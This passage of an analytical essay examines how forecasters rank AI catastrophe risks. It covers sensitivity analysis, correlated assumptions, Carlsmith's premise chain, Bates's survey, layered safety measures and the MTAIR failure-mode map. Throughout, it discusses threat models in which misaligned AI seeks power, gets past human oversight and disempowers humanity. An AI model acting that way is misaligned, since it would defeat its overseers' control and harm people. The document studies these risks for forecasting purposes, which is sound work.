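Changing one weight while "everything else stays the same" can mean different things. In the four-scenario version of the invented example, a unipolar outcome has a weight of 26%. Misalignment risk is about 19 points higher than structural risk in unipolar worlds and 2.4 points lower in multipolar ones, so the crossover, where the two risks are equal overall, seems to come at a unipolar weight of about 11%. But because unipolar worlds are more likely to have had a fast takeoff, moving weight from unipolar to multipolar worlds without changing the mix of speeds within each group also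 lowers the overall weight of a fast takeoff, from 20% to 13% at the crossover.

If the forecaster instead keeps the probability of a fast takeoff at 20% and changes only how likely each takeoff speed is to end with one dominant actor, misalignment stays just ahead even with no unipolar outcomes, at 5.7% against 5.6%. This calculation suits someone considering a policy that would break up the leading project without affecting the speed of AI progress. Someone who has learned that the world will be multipolar, and treats this as evidence of a slow takeoff, should use the earlier calculation.

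Another mistake is to treat a posterior scenario weight as an ordinary one. In the two-scenario example, misalignment overtakes structural risk when the ordinary weight on a fast takeoff reaches 9.7%. Because fast takeoffs are 3.5 times as dangerous, 27% of catastrophes follow a fast takeoff at that point, so the posterior crossover weight is 27%. A forecaster who compared their ordinary weight of 20% with that 27% would wrongly conclude that structural risk ranked first.

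The same error is easy to make with the scenario tree, because its 42% for a fast takeoff is a posterior weight. A reader could have an ordinary weight of 20% that is consistent with that figure. Replacing the 42% with 20% would then wrongly lower the share of catastrophes with misaligned AI from 64% to 61%.

Changing a posterior weight can also require changing the total risk. Suppose a reader raises the tree's 42% to 60% because they think fast takeoffs are more likely than the tree implies. If fast takeoffs are three times as dangerous as other takeoffs, the corresponding ordinary weight rises from 19% to 33%, and the total risk must also rise, from 26% to about 31%. Keeping the total at 26% would imply that AI is less dangerous at each speed than the tree implies.

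### Changing several inputs at once

Two changes can together reverse a ranking that neither would reverse alone. In the two-scenario example, misalignment still ranks first if only the weight of a fast takeoff falls, from 20% to 12%, or if only the conditional risk from misalignment in that scenario falls, from 30% to 20%. If both fall, the absolute risk is 4.2% from misalignment and 4.6% from structural failure, so structural failure ranks first.

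In an example from Chan and Darwiche, people are leaving a smoky building, and the network gives a 2.87% probability that someone tampered with the fire alarm. The user wants to know what would bring this below 1%. Changing any single number in the alarm's own probability table is not enough, but changing several together is. A user who tested those numbers one by one might therefore decide that they were irrelevant.

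*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) explains why one-at-a-time tests miss such cases. If a model has three uncertain inputs, every possible combination is a point in a cube. A test that starts at the centre and varies one input while the others stay fixed can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. The share of combinations left unexplored grows with the number of inputs. It is over 99.75% with ten inputs, and the scenario tree has 63 probabilities.

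The one-at-a-time method is adequate for a linear model, in which each input has the same effect regardless of the other inputs' values. Scenario estimates aren't linear in this sense, because they multiply weights by conditional risks. An extra percentage point on the weight of a fast takeoff matters much more if misalignment has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in that scenario than if it has a 10% chance.

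Saltelli and colleagues recommend global methods, which vary all the inputs together. They also separate two kinds of analysis that researchers often confuse. Uncertainty analysis measures how uncertain the result is, and sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs are responsible for that uncertainty.

In the two-scenario example, suppose the weight of a fast takeoff could be anywhere from 5% to 35%, and the conditional risk from misalignment in that scenario anywhere from 10% to 50%, with all combinations equally likely. Misalignment then leads structural risk in 78% of the combinations. If only the weight varies, misalignment leads over 84% of the weight's range, and if only the conditional risk varies, it leads over 90% of that risk's range.

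To answer the second question, the forecaster can calculate how much of the variance in misalignment's lead (how widely it is spread around its average) comes from each input. The weight accounts for about 53%, the conditional risk for 39%, and the interaction between them for the remaining 7%. Better evidence about takeoff speed would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the result somewhat more than better evidence about misalignment in a fast takeoff. This calculation assumes that the two inputs vary independently, which would be wrong if a race between developers raised both.

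These results depend on the ranges, and a forecaster can make a ranking look robust by choosing narrow ones. Saltelli and colleagues point out that an honest analysis may give an inconveniently wide range of results, which tempts modellers to adjust the uncertainty in their inputs until the output looks better. The tree uses single numbers throughout, so it required no choice of ranges, but the paper presenting it acknowledges that using distributions might overturn its main conclusion.

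### Reporting a ranking as a range

A forecaster can report the range of weights over which a ranking holds, along with their own estimate. In the two-scenario example, they might write: "Misalignment is the largest source of risk if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 10%, and it causes most catastrophes if that chance is above 19%. Our estimate is 20%, and we consider anything from 10% to 40% plausible." Readers would see that the first claim holds across the whole plausible range, while the second fails if the chance is only slightly lower than the forecaster's estimate.

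The report should also state the cut-off between fast and slow takeoff, whether the weight is ordinary or posterior, and the conditional risks. These risks affect the threshold, which would rise from 10% to about 16% if the risk from misalignment in a fast takeoff were 18% instead of 30%.

Sometimes the plausible range for a scenario's probability includes the point where the ranking changes. A forecaster who puts the probability of a fast takeoff between 5% and 30% can't give one ranking for the whole range, and reporting only the order at the midpoint would hide this. They can still report that misalignment overtakes structural risk once the probability exceeds about 10%. A reader who accepts the conditional risks but puts the probability of a fast takeoff at 6% would then know to rank structural risk first.

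## Correlated assumptions and the models that represent them

The previous test let the weight of a fast takeoff and the conditional risk from misalignment vary independently. But one unknown, such as how hard it is to align AI systems, could affect both.

### One unknown behind two inputs

Suppose a forecaster thinks alignment is equally likely to turn out hard or easy. If it is hard, that may be because training gives AI systems new abilities suddenly and in ways nobody understands, which would also make a fast takeoff more likely. The forecaster therefore gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance if alignment is hard and 10% if it is easy. Out of 1,000 invented futures:

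| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoffs | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Misalignment catastrophes in fast takeoffs | 75 (50%) | 5 (10%) | 80 (40%) |
| Slow takeoffs | 350 | 450 | 800 |
| Misalignment catastrophes in slow takeoffs | 12.25 (3.5%) | 2.25 (0.5%) | 14.5 (1.8%) |

The absolute risk from misalignment is 94.5 in 1,000, or about 9.5%.

A forecaster who overlooked the correlation between the inputs would average each one separately. The average weight of a fast takeoff is 20%, and the average risks are 30% in a fast takeoff and 2% in a slow one, as in the earlier two-scenario example. The resulting estimate, 20% × 30% + 80% × 2% = 7.6%, is too low.

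The 30% is wrong because it gives hard and easy alignment equal weight after a fast takeoff, when 150 of the 200 fast takeoffs happen in futures where alignment is hard. The risk given a fast takeoff is therefore 75% × 50% + 25% × 10% = 40%. Using this 40% and the 1.8% for a slow takeoff in the ordinary formula gives the correct total of about 9.5%.

The 40% already reflects the link between takeoff speed and alignment. As in the earlier example of a race between developers, a properly conditional estimate therefore doesn't need a separate correction for correlation.

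The size of the error is the covariance between the weight of a fast takeoff and the extra risk that a fast takeoff brings, which measures how far the two rise and fall together:

correct risk = risk from the separate averages + covariance.

A fast takeoff adds 46.5 percentage points of risk if alignment is hard and 9.5 if it is easy. Each figure is 18.5 points from their average of 28, and the weight on a fast takeoff is 10 points from its own average in both cases. The covariance is therefore 10% × 18.5 points, or 1.85 points, which is the difference between 7.6% and 9.45%.

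A fast takeoff could instead be less likely when alignment is hard, because developers might slow down if the difficulty were obvious. If a fast takeoff had a 10% chance when alignment was hard and a 30% chance when it was easy, the risk from misalignment would be about 5.8%. With misuse and structural risk unchanged at 3.0% and 4.4%, misalignment would cause 44% of catastrophes, compared with 56% under the original correlation.

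This kind of link can reverse the ranking of two sources of risk. Suppose the chance of a fast takeoff is 12% if alignment is hard and 4% if it is easy, for an average of 8%. Using the separate averages, the risk from misalignment is 4.2%, below the 4.8% from structural failure. Including the link raises the misalignment risk to 5.0%, which puts it first. The crossover weight of 9.7% from the two-scenario example no longer applies, because it was calculated from conditional risks that left out the link.

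The same problem arises when someone combines the views of several experts. Suppose one expert is sure alignment is hard, another is sure it is easy, and they give the figures in the table. Their estimates of the absolute risk are 17.45% and 1.45%, which average to 9.45%. Averaging their scenario weights and conditional risks first, then multiplying, gives 7.6% again. Finishing each expert's calculation before taking the average is safer.

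### Carlsmith's tests and the multiple-stage fallacy

Dependence also matters in estimates that multiply a chain of premises. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith's low and high values for his six premises give results from about 1% to 40%. To reach 40%, the six probabilities have to average about 86%.

Carlsmith also tried drawing the probabilities at random from ranges. This narrowed the spread of results a little, but he warns that such sampling misses some kinds of correlation. If each premise has a one-in-five chance of getting a high value, and the draws are independent, all six will be high only once in 15,625 draws. A single discovery could make this much more likely. For example, evidence that AI systems readily deceive their developers would raise both the chance that people deploy dangerous systems and the chance that nobody can stop them afterwards.

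A related objection to such chains is that a forecaster can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into enough steps, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named the "multiple-stage fallacy". A forecaster who won't give any premise more than 90% will get at most 53% from six premises and 28% from twelve, even if the event is nearly certain.

Carlsmith accepts that several biases could affect his method. People may find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier premises turned out to be true, and so give the later premises probabilities that are too low, as the forecaster above did by giving 30% instead of 40%. A catastrophe could happen even if one premise were false, for instance if people built dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. He would add a percentage point or two to his 5% for such cases.

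He replies that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. A forecaster who directly gives "AI takeover by 2070" a 30% chance may not have noticed that it requires developers to build certain systems, deploy them and then fail to correct them. Some events do need many conditions, and a possible bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises:

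| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build the systems in question | 65% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy | 35% |
| Dangerous systems disempower humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe | 20% |

The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%. As he admits, the agreement is only weak evidence against the objection, because he had already spent a long time thinking in terms of the six premises.

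The two versions are also slightly inconsistent. The short one doesn't require strong incentives to build the systems, so it covers every catastrophe in the long version and possibly others. Its probability should therefore be at least as high, but it is 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the long version. The difference is much smaller than Carlsmith's uncertainty, since his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. But comparing a long chain with a short one can catch larger errors.

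### How "Dissolving AI Risk" gets 1.6%

Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, written for a contest run by the Future Fund, takes random sampling further. The Future Fund, a grantmaker, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 15% if AGI is built. The essay is based on a survey in which 42 people interested in AI risk answered questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert.

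| Premise, assuming AGI exists and the earlier premises are true | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| At first, aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI encounters inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
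| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying the averages gives 18.7%. The third premise excludes misuse, so this estimate covers only out-of-control AI. The same answers imply a 27% chance that the first two premises are true and someone deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task (97.2% × 72.8% × 37.5%). The survey had no question about how often such a task would succeed, so it can't show whether misuse or misalignment is the larger risk.

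Bates then used a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had applied to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations. A computer randomly picks one respondent's answer for each of the six premises, multiplies the answers together, and repeats this 5,000 times.

Low answers affect the product much more than high ones. If four answers are 60% and the fifth is 10%, the product is 1.3%, and even a 100% answer to the last question can't raise it. Just over half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more.

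The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the simulation results. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. For example, the geometric mean of 40% and 0.1% is the square root of 0.4 × 0.001, or 2%, while their ordinary average is about 20%.

The ordinary average is the right one to use for the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 40% or 0.1%. Out of 2,000 futures, 1,000 have each level of risk, so about 401 of the 2,000 end in catastrophe, or 20%. A geometric mean can reasonably summarize people's differing opinions, but it doesn't give the expected number of catastrophes.

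Bates puts the ordinary average of the simulations at roughly 15%, close to the 18.7% obtained by multiplying the average answers. With independent sampling, the two should match except for chance and small adjustments to the data. Uncertainty about the premises therefore did little to reduce the average risk. Most of the fall to 1.6% comes from using a geometric mean.

The comparison with the Fermi paradox is also less helpful than it seems, because the average number of alien civilisations is a poor guide to whether any exist. If there is a 50% chance of ten billion civilisations and a 50% chance of none, the average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none. In the AI case, however, each simulation produces the probability of a single event, and averaging those probabilities gives the overall probability of that event.

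Bates puts less emphasis on the 1.6% figure than on the conclusion that the world is probably low-risk, with a small chance of being very dangerous. On this view, funders should spend more on finding out which kind of world it is. That advice depends on treating the spread of the simulations as a spread of possible worlds. But the simulations are built from disagreements among 42 people, which Bates considers the weakest part of the argument.

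### What mixing the answers does

Bates also calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For instance, AGI might first arrive as a detailed copy of a human brain, which would already have human values. How AGI arrives and how hard it is to align would then be correlated, and the sampling would have to account for that. Bates tried to adapt the method but concluded that doing so needed a better statistician.

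Mixing answers from different people removes any correlation between the answers. Suppose an optimist assigns each of two premises a probability of 20% and a pessimist assigns each 80%.

| | Products | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers stay together | 4%, 64% | 34% | 16% |
| Every possible mixture | 4%, 16%, 16%, 64% | 25% | 16% |

Mixing the answers lowers the ordinary average from 34% to 25%, because it pairs some of the pessimist's answers with the optimist's. The geometric mean stays at 16% because it doesn't depend on how the answers are paired. Keeping each respondent's answers together would therefore have left Bates's 1.6% roughly unchanged, but it could have greatly changed the ordinary average and the proportion of low-risk worlds.

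The survey provides weak evidence that correlation matters. Respondents' direct estimates of the risk averaged 23.2%, while multiplying their average probabilities for each premise gave 18.7%. For the self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Bates regards the overall results as consistent, but correlated answers would produce a gap in this direction. The multiple-stage fallacy would too, if respondents slightly underestimated the probability of each premise.

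Merging some of the premises, which reduced them from six to four, barely changed the geometric mean. This suggests the number of steps isn't the main reason for the low result. But the check still sampled each premise independently, so it didn't test the effect of correlation.

### Safety measures that fail together

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity could survive. They describe four:

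- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful
- humanity bans the research that would make it so
- powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity
- people reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals.

They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Disaster happens only if all four fail, so the risk depends partly on whether their failures are correlated.

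To calculate the risk, they multiply the chance that the first layer fails by the chance that each later layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of these chances is 50%, the risk of destruction is 6.25%. At 90% each it is about 66%, and at 10% each it is only 0.01%. (The paper says the most optimistic of these forecasters considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the most pessimistic one does. That is really the ratio of their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival are 99.99% and 34%, which differ by a factor of about three.)

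The method allows for dependence as long as the forecaster really supposes that the earlier layers have failed. Suppose, however, that each layer has a 50% chance of failing when considered separately, and that all four depend on whether AI safety turns out to be a hard problem. In a hard world each layer has an 80% chance of failing, in an easy world 20%, and the two worlds are equally likely. The chance that all four fail is

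(0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴) / 2 = 20.6%,

more than three times the 6.25% for independent layers. The first failure is a sign that the world is hard, so the chance that the second layer fails rises to 68%. It rises again to 76% for the third and 79% for the fourth.

Cappelen and colleagues say that the four survival stories face structurally independent challenges, but they acknowledge that the problems with alignment and oversight overlap. If AI systems conflict with humans over resources, they are less likely to have acceptable goals and harder to control. Alignment and oversight are therefore probably more likely to fail together than separate estimates would imply.

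Improving one layer can even weaken another. In one of the paper's scenarios, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Without that disaster, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. A forecaster who counted only the benefit to oversight would overestimate how much the technology reduced the risk.

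The paper's total combines misuse with misalignment, since it counts destruction by terrorists using AI as well as by AI itself. To divide the total between the two, a forecaster would need separate chances of failure for each. Scientific barriers would protect against both, but AI that obeys its users might not help much against terrorists.

### Conditional probability tables

A Bayesian network shows links like these as arrows between variables. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it.

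In the invented example, alignment difficulty has no parents. It has an arrow to takeoff speed, and both have arrows to misalignment catastrophe. The network needs these tables:

| Variable | Parents | Probabilities needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | None | 50% |
| Takeoff is fast | Alignment difficulty | 30% if hard, 10% if easy |
| Misalignment causes a catastrophe | Alignment difficulty and takeoff speed | 50% if hard and fast, 3.5% if hard and slow, 10% if easy and fast, 0.5% if easy and slow |

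To find the probability of any complete future, you multiply one entry from each table. For a catastrophe after a fast takeoff with hard alignment, that is 50% × 30% × 50% = 7.5%, the 75 in 1,000 from before. You can also use the network to reason backwards. Learning that takeoff was fast raises the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to 75%.

Each new parent multiplies the size of the table. If the forecaster thinks a race between developers also affects the risk of a catastrophe, they need a probability with and without a race for each of the four existing combinations, or eight in total. Another yes-or-no parent would raise the total to 16, and a table with ten yes-or-no parents would have 1,024 probabilities. A parent with three possible values triples the table instead of doubling it.

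The number of probabilities in the 2023 scenario tree doubled with each variable, from one for competition to two for takeoff speed, four for polarity and eight for alignment, for a total of 15. Few people could give 1,024 meaningful probabilities, so a forecaster has to leave out some arrows.

Leaving out arrows reduces the number of probabilities a forecaster has to estimate. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are over a million possible futures, and a full description would need a probability for nearly every one. If no variable has more than three parents, the network needs at most 160 probabilities. But each missing arrow assumes that one variable doesn't directly depend on another. If the forecaster left out the arrow from alignment difficulty to takeoff speed and gave a fast takeoff a 20% probability whether or not alignment was hard, the estimated misalignment risk would again be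 7.6%.

### The MTAIR map

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, whose members included David Manheim, attempted a much larger map and began publishing it in 2021. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), covers how advanced AI might arrive, how quickly it might improve, what safety research could achieve, and how things might go wrong.

Takeoff speed affects several later parts of the map. *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* assumes that misalignment is more likely when progress is faster, because people have less time to notice and correct bad behaviour. Faster growth also makes a decisive strategic advantage more likely by widening the leader's advantage over rivals, and it makes society more likely to depend on AI, so that people can't simply switch the systems off.

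The map divides catastrophes mainly according to whether any project or coalition gains a decisive advantage:

| Failure mode | Decisive advantage? | Requires misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophically misaligned" AI | Yes | No, the people who control it could cause the catastrophe instead |
| "Slow-rolling catastrophe": many systems pursue poor stand-ins for what people want | No | Yes |
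| "Correlated automation failure": many systems seek influence and together take power | No | Yes |
| "Extreme Moloch": competition between people destroys most of what they value | No | No |

Despite its name, the first category includes misuse. "Extreme Moloch" is a structural risk, because AI gives people what they ask for and the harm comes from competition among them. The map therefore covers all the main sources of risk except accidents, but its categories don't match those sources exactly.

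A faster takeoff can make one kind of misalignment catastrophe more likely and another less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI is misaligned in 50% of fast takeoffs and 30% of slow ones, and that someone gains a decisive advantage in 60% of fast takeoffs and 20% of slow ones. If misalignment and decisive advantage are independent at each speed, they occur together in 30% of fast takeoffs and 6% of slow ones. Misalignment without a decisive advantage occurs in 20% of fast takeoffs and 24% of slow ones, so a faster takeoff could reduce the risk from many competing systems even though it makes each system more likely to be misaligned.

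The map also includes a simple estimate of whether a leader could dominate through economic growth alone, which compares the leader's head start with the time it would need to produce more than half of the world's output. A project that begins with 1% of the world economy needs between six and seven doublings to equal the rest, if the rest doesn't grow. That would take a little over three years if the project doubled every six months, but less than seven months if it doubled every month, so a much shorter head start would be enough.

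The project treats half of world output as an upper limit on the advantage a group needs to take power, since it can also do so by other means. Hitler took over Germany mainly by manipulating its political system, without first controlling most of its economy. The true threshold is therefore very uncertain, and so is the link from takeoff speed to polarity.

The part of the map on failure modes relies on simple rules. A correlated automation failure, for example, requires that AI is misaligned, that it seeks influence, that society depends on it, and that nobody has a decisive advantage. A node with four yes-or-no parents normally needs a table of 16 probabilities, but 15 of those are zero if all four conditions are necessary. The project's members thought this logic was too absolute. They also left out recovery after a temporary loss of control, and worlds in which some powerful systems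 are aligned and others aren't.

MTAIR developed its model's structure much further than its probability estimates. The summary report describes an initial software version that can take such estimates, and a separate post, *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, is about getting them from experts. Bates expected the project to replace the essay's survey figures with more definitive ones.

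A demonstration of the software did include numbers. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a later thesis on the subject, the demonstration used Carlsmith's model for the "inside view", the part of the estimate based on a detailed argument instead of general track records. That model has no separate variable for takeoff speed. The map details how takeoff speed could affect each failure mode, but it doesn't supply the scenario weights and conditional risks needed to rank them.

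### Turning written arguments into networks

Building such a model by hand takes a long time. Meyer (2025) tries to automate the work with language models in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, the thesis that includes that chapter. The system, AMTAIR, first extracts the claims in a text and the links between them, then adds probabilities to produce a Bayesian network. Meyer demonstrated it on Carlsmith's argument and reports that it reduced weeks of work to minutes, but calls its validation preliminary.

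AMTAIR can lose the links between assumptions. In the thesis's *Discussion* chapter, Meyer gives the example of a sentence in which current methods might achieve alignment, but commercial pressure to improve AI at the expense of safety could make technical solutions insufficient. AMTAIR might extract the claims about alignment and commercial pressure without connecting them. A person therefore has to check the structure before the system adds any probabilities.

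Meyer also considers the objection that a Bayesian network can misrepresent the risk by leaving out correlations. One remedy is to add a variable for a hidden common cause. For example, the culture of AI research might affect both how quickly capabilities advance and how much developers invest in safety. Another is to use a copula, a function that links several uncertain quantities without changing their individual probability distributions.

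If nobody knows how strong the correlation is, a forecaster can calculate the result under several assumptions. In the invented example with a 20% weight for a fast takeoff, misalignment risk was 5.8%, 7.6% or 9.5%, depending on whether hard alignment made a fast takeoff less likely, had no effect on it or made it more likely. Structural risk was 4.4%, so misalignment ranked first in all three cases. With a weight of 8%, the ranking depended on the correlation, so it would be worth learning more about the correlation.
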